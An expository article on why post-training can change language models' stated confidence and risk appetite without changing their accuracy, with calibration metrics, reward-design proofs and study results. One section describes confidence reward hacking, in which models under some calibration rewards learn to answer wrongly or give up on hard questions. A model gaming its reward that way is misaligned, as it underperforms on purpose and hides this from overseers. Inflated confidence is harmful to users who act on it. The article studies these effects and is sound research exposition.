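# When an AI advisor's confidence changes but its accuracy does not

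## Confidence, accuracy and risk appetite as separate quantities

People increasingly ask language models questions with no settled answer, such as whether a rival will cut its prices or whether to move savings out of cash. The reply usually includes some sign of how sure the model is, such as a percentage or a word like "probably", and readers use that sign to decide how far to follow the advice. But how sure the model sounds, how often it is right, and how readily it recommends a gamble over a safe option are separate quantities, and each can change while the others stay the same.

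Suppose two advisors each make 100 yes-or-no forecasts, and each gets 60 right. The first puts 60% on every forecast, and the second puts 90%. They are equally accurate, but a client who trusts the percentages will do worse with the second. That client would think 90 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the second advisor's forecast comes true, but such tickets are worth 60 cents on average.

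### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers or forecasts that turn out right, which is 60% for both advisors. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated advisor is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. The first advisor is perfectly calibrated. The second is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points.

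The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of those that are right, and confₘ their average confidence. Each advisor's answers all fall in one bin, so the first has an ECE of |0.60 − 0.60| = 0 and the second |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. The choice of bins is a convention that varies between papers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, while *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses ten with equal numbers of answers. A more serious limitation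 is that the absolute value discards the direction of the error, so an underconfident advisor could also have an ECE of 0.30. Average confidence minus accuracy shows the direction.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability fᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 if the forecast was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better. For the first advisor the sum is 0.60 × (0.60 − 1)² + 0.40 × (0.60 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24. For the second it is 0.60 × (0.90 − 1)² + 0.40 × (0.90 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33. Almost all of the second advisor's penalty comes from the 40 misses. An advisor that said 50% every time would provide no information but would score 0.25, which is better than the second advisor's score.

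Neither advisor helps a client tell the good forecasts from the bad ones, because the percentage never varies. This ability is called discrimination, and researchers often measure it by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5, which both advisors score, is no better than chance.

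Perfect discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who puts 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. The ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, but the overconfidence is enormous. In a less extreme case, a third advisor also gets 60 of 100 forecasts right, but says 70% on half of them (35 of 50 come true) and 50% on the other half (25 of 50). A fourth makes the same forecasts but adds 20 points to each percentage.

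| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on everything | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on everything | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 70% on half, 50% on half | 0.60 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 90% on half, 70% on half | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Adding the same amount d to every confidence does not affect discrimination, because whichever of two answers had the higher confidence still has it. It does change calibration, and for an advisor who started out perfectly calibrated, the Brier score grows by exactly d², as in 0.23 + 0.20² = 0.27 and, for the first pair, 0.24 + 0.30² = 0.33. This holds only while the confidences stay below 100%. If both groups reach 100%, the difference between them disappears and discrimination is lost.

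AUROC has a weakness when the models being compared differ in accuracy. Servajean and Servajean point out that a model's skill at the task limits how much information is available for rating its own answers, so a lower AUROC may reflect weaker answers rather than worse confidence ratings. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′, the level of task skill that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by actual task skill, d′, gives 1 when the ratings use all the available information. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all scored below 1 on three two-choice language tasks.

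### Three channels of expressed confidence

A language model's confidence can be read from three sources. The first is a number the model states when the prompt asks for one. The second is its use of words of doubt or certainty, such as "perhaps" or "clearly". The third is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, tokens being the words or word fragments it reads and writes. That probability means little for long answers, so Xie and colleagues append the question "Is this answer correct?" and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The choice of source depends partly on access. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that the scores behind token probabilities are often hidden from users, who are left with stated numbers and words.

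The channels can give very different results. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, put ten-option questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark to five small models, which got between 16% and 29% right. Stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. On easier benchmarks the two channels had similar calibration errors, and neither was consistently better, so the gap on MMLU-Pro is partly due to its difficulty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared all three channels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by asking for a confidence in each answer option in turn. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE was 0.11 by token probability, 0.41 by stated percentage and 0.45 by verbal rating. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a review by Steyvers and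 Peters, who also found stated confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence.

Token probabilities can change with the text before an answer, which is a reason not to treat them as the model's real confidence and dismiss the confidence it states. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five open models and four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed a prompt asking for a best guess and a probability. AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757. A uniform increase in scores would have left AUROC unchanged, so the prompt must also have changed how the answers ranked. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it looked better than token probability measured after the bare question and worse than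 token probability measured after the longer prompt.

Words have a different problem, because the same hedge can stand for different levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the question again several times and checking how often the new replies contradicted the sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each hedge, testing 13 models on 11 datasets. For GPT-5, a hedge's average differed from the internal confidence by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. The ranking of hedges from weak to strong was more consistent, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. Without them, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So a finding that a model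 "became more confident" means little unless we know which channel the researchers measured and what prompt they used.

### Risk appetite and optimism

Consider a choice between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. Both are worth $50 on average. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, explains why people with identical beliefs can still choose differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, the theory has one function for beliefs (the probabilities pᵢ) and another for how much the person values each outcome (the utilities u(xᵢ)), and it ranks options by

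EU = Σᵢ pᵢ × u(xᵢ)

Someone who values every dollar equally, u(x) = x, is indifferent between a sure $50 and a fair coin flip for $100, because 0.5 × 100 = 50. Someone with u(x) = √x gets a utility of √50 ≈ 7.1 from the sure money and 0.5 × √100 = 5 from the gamble, so they take the sure money. Someone with u(x) = x² gets 2,500 from the sure money and 5,000 from the gamble, so they gamble. All three believe the coin is fair, but they differ in risk appetite, the willingness to choose an uncertain option over a safer one when the probabilities and payoffs are the same.

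The proviso about probabilities matters because a change in beliefs can look like a change in risk appetite. The square-root client would also take the gamble if they came to think the chance of winning was above 71%, since 0.71 × 10 just exceeds √50. An observer who saw only the choice could not tell whether the client's beliefs or risk appetite had changed. A clean measurement of risk appetite therefore requires a question that states the odds.

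Philosophers disagree about whether the utility curve should represent risk appetite. The encyclopedia describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Expected utility theory has to give both drinkers the same curve, whereas rival theories add a separate function for the weight a person puts on bad outcomes. Defining risk appetite by the choice itself, at fixed odds and payoffs, does not settle this disagreement.

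Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, applied the method to language models. They had each model choose between pairs of lotteries and found the utility function that best predicted its choices. The best function predicted 94% of held-out choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. "Risk appetite" therefore describes a stable pattern in some models but is at best a rough average in others.

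Optimism is also a separate quantity, which psychologists define as "the expectation that one's own outcomes will generally be positive". An optimist puts a high probability on the project succeeding, but a forecaster can be confident of any outcome, so a gloomy advisor who is 95% sure of bankruptcy may well be overconfident. In people, optimism and risk-taking are only loosely related. Dohmen, Quercia and Willrodt (2022), in *On the Psychology of the Relation between Optimism and Risk Taking*, found a rank correlation of 0.25 between optimism and self-reported willingness to take risks, in a sample made up mostly of students. Their evidence suggests that optimists mainly pay more attention to the good outcome, rather than misjudging its probability. This makes optimism a little harder to separate from risk appetite, because somebody who accepts that the coin is fair but dwells on the $100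 will choose the gamble more often, and a lottery test will record that as risk appetite.

When a model can decline to answer, its confidence should affect the risks it takes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining earns 0. An answer given with confidence c has an expected value of c − (1 − c)λ, so the model should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 10 points, the threshold is about 91%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that models hardly ever declined, even on very hard questions. At penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on the hardest set averaged 67%, and its choices matched the rule on only 26% of questions. A large risk appetite is a poor explanation, since even a risk-seeking model should respond when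 the penalty grows a thousandfold. The models' stated confidence seems to have had little to do with their decisions to answer. Servajean and Servajean did see a response to stakes, however. When a prompt marked one of two possible answers as the dangerous one to give, all three of their models shifted their choices accordingly. Those models could not decline, which may explain the difference.

### Post-training, editing and prompting

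A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the stored numbers that turn input text into probabilities. In the first stage of training, developers run vast amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights to raise the probability of each piece of text that actually came next. Post-training is any training after that. In fine-tuning, developers continue the same process on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and each update makes the highly rated ones more probable. Preference training uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Xie and colleagues argue that fine-tuning keeps probabilities close to the frequencies in the training data, whereas reinforcement learning and preference training push them towards certainty.

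A researcher can edit a model without a training run by changing particular weights directly or by intervening on the activations, the temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a given text. One common intervention is to replace the activations at a single point with their average over many inputs to see what this disrupts. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence (2026)* did this at the line break just after a model's answer and at the last token before its confidence rating, and both replacements disrupted the stated confidence. Activations at the line break also accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence over and above what token probabilities could explain. This is consistent with the disagreement between channels and suggests that an edit could change one channel without changing another.

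Prompting changes a model's input text but not its weights, and anyone can do it. It can still have large effects on risk appetite. Besides the lotteries, Wang and colleagues gave their models a 13-item questionnaire on financial risk tolerance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 under a neutral prompt, 44.6 under one with an aggressive tone and 15.9 under a cautious one. Prompting can change confidence just as easily. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own.

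### When a shift counts as decoupled

A decoupled shift is a change in expressed confidence or risk appetite without a matching change in accuracy. Testing for one requires two versions of a model (or one model under two prompts), the same questions for both, and a margin for accuracy fixed in advance, say 2 percentage points. If accuracy stays within the margin while average confidence clearly moves, the shift is decoupled. For example, an advisor might go from 60% to 90% confidence on every forecast and still get 60 of 100 right. A drop from 90% to 60% with the same accuracy would also be decoupled, though it would be an improvement, because the term does not imply that the advice got worse. Showing that accuracy stayed within the margin requires its own statistical test, because a small sample can easily fail to reveal a real difference.

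The measure of risk appetite is how often the model chooses a gamble over a safer option when the question states the odds and payoffs. The two options should have the same average payoff. Otherwise, a model that has only become better at arithmetic will choose the gamble more often when its average payoff is higher, and will seem more willing to take risks.

The 2-point margin makes this a strict test, and it will miss some real cases. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training nearly tripled Qwen3 30B's ECE, from 0.040 to 0.113, while its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.1%, well within the margin. Gemma 3 4B falls outside it because its accuracy rose 7.5 points, but its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.38, far more than that gain could explain. A researcher can still argue for a decoupled shift in such a case by showing that the gap between confidence and accuracy widened, but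 the argument then needs more than a simple comparison.

Two versions may also each get 60 questions right without getting the same 60 right, so discrimination is worth checking as well as the averages. The scoring method has to stay the same too. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering a set of science questions, average accuracy was 14% under a scorer that read only the first character of each reply, compared with 80% under the other prompts. Having the models add a final answer letter to the same reasoning brought the figure back to 81%.

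## Theory: why training can raise confidence without adding knowledge

Reinforcement learning makes highly rated replies more probable, so its effect on confidence depends on how the rating treats confidence. Suppose a model's answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence c between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reward is a formula in y and c, and training pushes the model towards the answers and confidences with the highest average reward.

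### A bonus for sounding sure

Take a reward of one point for a right answer plus a small bonus, of size b, for sounding sure:

R = y + b × c, with average value p + b × c

The average reward rises with c for any p, so the best confidence to state is 100%, whether the question is a coin flip or a well-known fact. The bonus doesn't change which answer is best, because the answer with the highest p still earns the most. Training on this reward could therefore push confidence to 100% without changing accuracy, which is the simplest form of a decoupled shift.

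Developers are unlikely to add such a bonus on purpose, but human raters may introduce one. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that people who compare pairs of replies tend to mark down admissions of uncertainty, so a model trained on their choices learns to sound certain. The argument is conceptual and gives no estimate of b. DeVilling adds that a model can attach well-calibrated percentages to its answers and still phrase every answer as plain fact, so the bonus might affect wording more than percentages.

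Without the bonus, the average reward is p regardless of the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, object that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sure answer. The reward creates no incentive to raise stated confidence or to keep it where it is, so even a very small b would be enough to move it.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues instead subtract the squared error of the stated confidence:

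R = y − (c − y)²

The squared error averages p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which simplifies to (c − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting this from p gives

average R = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence, c, equals the chance that the answer is right, p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27. When c = p, the expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

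The formula separates knowledge from reporting. Only a better answer can raise p², while (c − p)² depends on how far the stated confidence is from p. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) proves a similar result for models that search for evidence before forecasting events. Their expected shortfall from a perfect forecast is the sum of an information gap, due to evidence the model did not find, and a reporting gap, due to misstating what its evidence supports. A decoupled shift changes only the reporting gap.

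A real training run may contain both influences. Adding the bonus b × c to the squared-error reward raises the best confidence from p to p + b/2, capped at 100%. A bonus of 0.4 would raise every stated confidence by 20 points, which is the difference between the third and fourth advisors in the earlier table.

### Confidence reward hacking

Training on the squared error alone can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose so that its confidence will be accurate. An answer with honest confidence p scores −p(1 − p) on average, which is negative unless the outcome is certain. A deliberately wrong answer, stated at 0% confidence, gets a perfect score of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

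Adding a point for correctness prevents this only if the penalty is not too heavy. The table gives the average reward for making a best effort and reporting confidence honestly. The log penalty is −ln(c) for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

| Chance of being right | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error alone | 0 | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0 |
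| Correctness minus squared error | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 0 | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 | 1 |

Wherever an entry is negative, giving up scores higher than trying. This happens below a 50% chance of being right with the doubled penalty, and below about 65% with the log penalty. A model could therefore learn to give up on hard questions while answering easy ones properly. Its overall accuracy might even rise during training, which would hide the problem.

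Tan and colleagues saw both forms in a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B. Under the squared error alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. Under the doubled penalty, accuracy collapsed on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed on another. On a set of reading questions with some source passages removed, accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under a correctness-only reward.

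They also worked out which rewards a model cannot game in this way. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one, both smooth functions. The conditions are:

1. f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every confidence between 0 and 1. Call this common value h(c).
2. h(c) is never positive.
3. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

Given the first condition, the slope of the average reward with respect to c is (c − p) × h(c). Under the second, the average reward never falls as c rises to p and never rises after that, so no confidence earns more than c = p. If h(c) is always negative, c = p is the only best choice. The third condition deals with effort. With honest confidence, the average reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p) as p grows. Since f never falls and g never rises, a right answer that is worth at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence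 is worth at least as much at every confidence. An answer that is more likely to be right therefore never earns less on average.

Correctness minus squared error passes, with h(c) = −2 throughout. It only just meets the third condition, because f and g are both 0 at c = 0, and any heavier penalty fails. The log penalty fails because f falls without limit as c approaches 0. A correctness-only reward, with h(c) = 0, passes in a weak sense, because the reward is the same whether or not the stated confidence is honest. The proof assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, and it describes the best possible behaviour, which a training run may not reach.

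If training stops before a model's confidence reaches the optimum, the result also depends on how heavily the reward penalizes errors on each side. One reward that meets all three conditions gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If p is 60%, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.077 compared with stating 60%, while stating 40% lowers it by only 0.038, so this reward favours underconfidence in a half-trained model. With squared error, the loss is 0.04 in both cases. Other rewards favour overconfidence, and the models that Tan and colleagues trained mostly erred in the direction their rewards favoured.

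### Likelihood and reward

Another argument concerns the probabilities a model gives to its words. In the first stage of training, the loss on a piece of text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a model puts 90% on one of two completions and that completion is right 60% of the time, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 0.98. Lowering the 90% to 60% cuts the loss to 0.67. A miscalibrated model could therefore reduce its loss through a simple adjustment. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a short general version of this argument. If the probability of every text whose probability exceeds some threshold is multiplied by a common factor, the slope of the loss at a factor of 1 equals the miscalibration at that threshold. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*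 (2023) gives the underlying theorem, that a predictor is close to calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce its loss much.

The theorem leaves open whether training gets that far. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to whole answers grouped by meaning. They prove the link between calibration and the absence of easy improvements, but they rely on the plausible assumption that large models find all the easy improvements. Their account also requires a model to be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. They therefore expect calibration to fail when a model reasons step by step and reaches its answer only at the end.

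A model can be calibrated to its training text and still get many facts wrong. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument for calibration also does not carry over to stated percentages, because likelihood training teaches a model how often people write "90% sure" in a given context, which need not be related to how often the model itself is right.

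Reward maximisation, by contrast, can push a model's confidence above its accuracy. Suppose that on some type of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and nothing in the question shows which case applies. Likelihood training leads to a probability of 60% on A. Under a correctness-only reward, a model that gives A with probability q earns 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q on average, which is highest at q = 1. The probability on A therefore goes to 100%, though A is still right only 60% of the time. If the model always gave its top answer, its accuracy does not change. If it drew answers at random from its probabilities, its accuracy rises from 52% to 60%, far less than the rise in confidence from 60% to 100%.

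Xie and colleagues argue informally that repeated updates compound even a slight advantage until the favoured answer is nearly certain. They do not prove this, and their own test gives it only mixed support, since calibration error fell slightly after further reinforcement learning as accuracy rose. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, offer a formal version, stating that without a term in the reward that favours variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct reply. This is too strong, because spreading the probability over several correct replies earns the same reward. It also describes questions that the model has learned to answer correctly, where certainty is justified. Overconfidence arises when that certainty carries over to similar questions with different answers, and the paper gives only an informal argument for that step.

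Ma and colleagues also claim that improving an overconfident model's accuracy and improving its calibration require changing the model in opposite directions. They reason that correct replies tend to have higher confidence, so making them more probable raises average confidence when it needs to fall. Their derivation treats the accuracy that confidence has to match as fixed, although higher accuracy would close part of the gap. Their claim about the direction of each training step is compatible with the result of Damani and colleagues, which concerns where the best outcome lies.

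The strongest evidence against a general rule is in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025). They trained models to forecast yes-or-no outcomes under a reward that favours honest probabilities. Two standard reinforcement learning methods produced well-calibrated forecasts, but a third, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), produced extreme overconfidence at almost the same accuracy. GRPO samples several replies to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Removing the division fixed the overconfidence.

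This happens because the division changes how much each outcome counts. Let p now be the true chance of the event, and suppose the model's forecasts cluster around c. Under a log or squared-error reward, the spread of rewards is proportional to 1 − c when the event happens and to c when it does not. Dividing by that spread in effect multiplies the true odds, p/(1 − p), by roughly c/(1 − c). For an event with a 70% chance and forecasts near 70%, the odds rise from 2.33 to 5.44, or a probability of 84%. As the forecasts rise towards 84%, the target rises again, and this continues until they reach the highest forecast allowed. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, forecasts for every event with a chance above 50% ended there, and forecasts for every event below 50% ended at the lowest value allowed. Ye and colleagues show that with three or more outcomes the same step can also flatten the probabilities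 or shift them from one outcome to another. Sharpening is therefore likely under some rewards and algorithms, but reward maximisation does not make it inevitable.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance p of being right earns p points on average, while declining earns nothing, so guessing is always the better policy. Only one of the ten prominent evaluations they reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

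On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. When the prompt explained how errors would count, GPT-5-mini also scored higher on accuracy. Its earlier deficit was therefore at least partly due to its policy on when to answer rather than a lack of knowledge.

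The claim about the best policy is proved, but its extension to trained models is informal. The extension assumes that developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores, which is plausible but not covered by the proof. The argument also concerns whether a model answers, and does not directly address the confidence it states. A model could guess at every question and label each guess "20% sure" without lowering its score. Explaining why guessing would lead to overconfidence requires a further assumption, for example that graders or raters mark down answers labeled as uncertain.

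### Why a risky choice does not reveal a belief

A model that stops declining may have become surer of its answers, or it may have become readier to risk an error. The same ambiguity affects advice. Suppose an advisor used to recommend a safe course worth S and, after an update, recommends a venture worth G if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Nobody has stated the odds. Let p be the advisor's probability of success and let its utility for money be u(x) = xᵃ, where a below 1 means caution and a above 1 a liking for risk. It recommends the venture when

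p × Gᵃ ≥ Sᵃ, which is the same as p^(1/a) ≥ S/G

A single recommendation gives one inequality in two unknowns, belief and risk appetite, so we cannot use it to separate them, as the earlier example of the square-root client showed.

With utility curves of this kind, more choices about the same venture would not separate the advisor's belief from its attitude to risk, because varying S and G can reveal only the value of p^(1/a). That value is 0.5 for a risk-neutral advisor who puts the chance of success at 50%, a risk-lover who puts it at 25% (a = 2), and a cautious advisor who puts it at 71% (a = ½). All three would give the same recommendation at every pair of stakes. The difference still matters because a record of outcomes can be used to check an advisor's probability estimates but not its attitude to risk.

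Lottery tests avoid the problem by stating the odds. Asking the model for its probability works less well, because training may have changed the number it gives.

### What a shift costs the user

If a user gains 1 by acting on right advice, loses 3 by acting on wrong advice and gets 0 by doing nothing, the earlier rule for when a model should answer applies with a penalty λ of 3. Acting on advice that has a chance p of being right is worth 4p − 3 on average, so a user who trusts the stated confidence will act when it exceeds 75%. If an advisor is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence, the user does nothing and loses nothing. If training raises the stated confidence to 90% but not the accuracy, the user acts every time. Over 100 pieces of advice, the user gains 60 from the right ones and loses 120 from the wrong ones, an average loss of 0.6 each.

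The shift is harmless if it does not change what the user does. A rise from 60% to 74% leaves this user below the threshold. If the advice is right 80% of the time, raising the stated confidence from 80% to 95% makes no difference either, since the user acts in both cases and gains 0.2 per call. A user who stands to lose only 1 has a threshold of 50% and would have acted on the 60% advice anyway. Someone who has learned to subtract 30 points from the advisor's stated confidence is safe too. Underconfidence can also hurt the user. If advice that is right 80% of the time is stated at 70%, the first user does not act on it and misses the gain of 0.2 per call.

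The damage therefore depends on both the user's threshold and the size of the shift. Suppose users' thresholds t are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and scale the stakes so that each user gains 1 − t from acting on right advice and loses t from acting on wrong advice. Raising the stated confidence from p to c misleads users whose thresholds lie between p and c, and each of them loses t − p. Averaged over all users, the loss is (c − p)²/2, or 0.045 for a rise from 60% to 90%. The reward y − (c − y)² is exactly twice the average payoff of this population. Tan and colleagues prove that weighting thresholds unequally still produces a reward that meets their conditions, so a developer who knows which decisions users face could train for those decisions.

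## Before-and-after tests of post-training: confidence

The most direct way to measure how post-training affects confidence is to ask a model the same questions before and after it. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2023 and, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), found that training on human feedback had made the model's answer probabilities less well calibrated. Leng and colleagues later suggested that this happens because reward models, which score replies in place of human raters during training, tend to favour confident replies.

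### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Developers of open models often publish two versions: a base model that has had only the first stage of training, and an instruction-tuned model that has also learned to follow requests in a chat. Chat software wraps each message in a template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Earlier tests had changed the weights and the template together. To separate their effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared three conditions on MMLU: the base model with a plain prompt, the instruction-tuned model with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with its chat template. They used the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence in that option.

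| Model | Accuracy: base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | ECE: base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
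| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, the new weights added 3.7 points of accuracy and 0.131 of ECE, and the template added another 1.1 points and 0.027. The weights therefore account for about five-sixths of the increase in ECE. The effect ranges from 0.02 for the larger Llama model to 0.32 for the smaller Gemma. The comparison cannot show which part of each developer's training was responsible.

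This ECE covers all four options of each question, not only the one the model would choose. As long as the four probabilities sum to roughly 100%, average confidence stays near 25%, which is also the share of options that are right, so a higher ECE cannot come from a uniform rise in confidence. The probabilities became too extreme, with too much on the top choice and too little on the rest. Reward maximisation can produce this kind of sharpening.

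Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly how confident they were in each option, and the instruction-tuned models were again less well calibrated. From the base models to the tuned models in chat format, average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.10 to 0.29 for the probability of a "true" verdict, from 0.39 to 0.61 for stated percentages and from 0.34 to 0.50 for verbal ratings. The design fixes the accuracy of the rated answers, because one option in four is right whichever version rates them. Better knowledge could justify a larger gap in confidence between right and wrong options, but not higher total confidence across the four.

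### The same answer as the model's own or the user's

In the chat format, the option being judged normally appears as the model's own reply. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that this position raises confidence by itself, so they ran the comparison mentioned earlier, with the same option in the model's turn or the user's. The average difference was 18 points for stated percentages, 16 for the probability of "true" and 27 for verbal ratings. The difference in percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model they tested, showed a difference of 11 points in percentages and 22 in verbal ratings.

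A model's confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Some plainly wrong options received almost no confidence as the user's answer but up to 60% as the model's.

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model in effect treats having given an answer as evidence for it, as though it would have answered differently if it had been unsure. In the percentage test, the wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which could account for some of the difference. Most of the "own" answers were planted, because the researchers inserted all four options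 in turn. This makes the comparison cleaner, since the answers being compared are identical and therefore equally accurate, but it is unlike ordinary use. The effect also appeared outside multiple choice but was smaller, at 10 points in stated percentages on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and 17 points on MMLU questions without listed options.

### One model trained three ways

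Comparisons between published models mix the effects of many training steps. Xie and colleagues instead trained three copies of one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks, using supervised fine-tuning for one copy, GRPO for another, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) for the third. DPO is a common form of preference training that needs no separate reward model.

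| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

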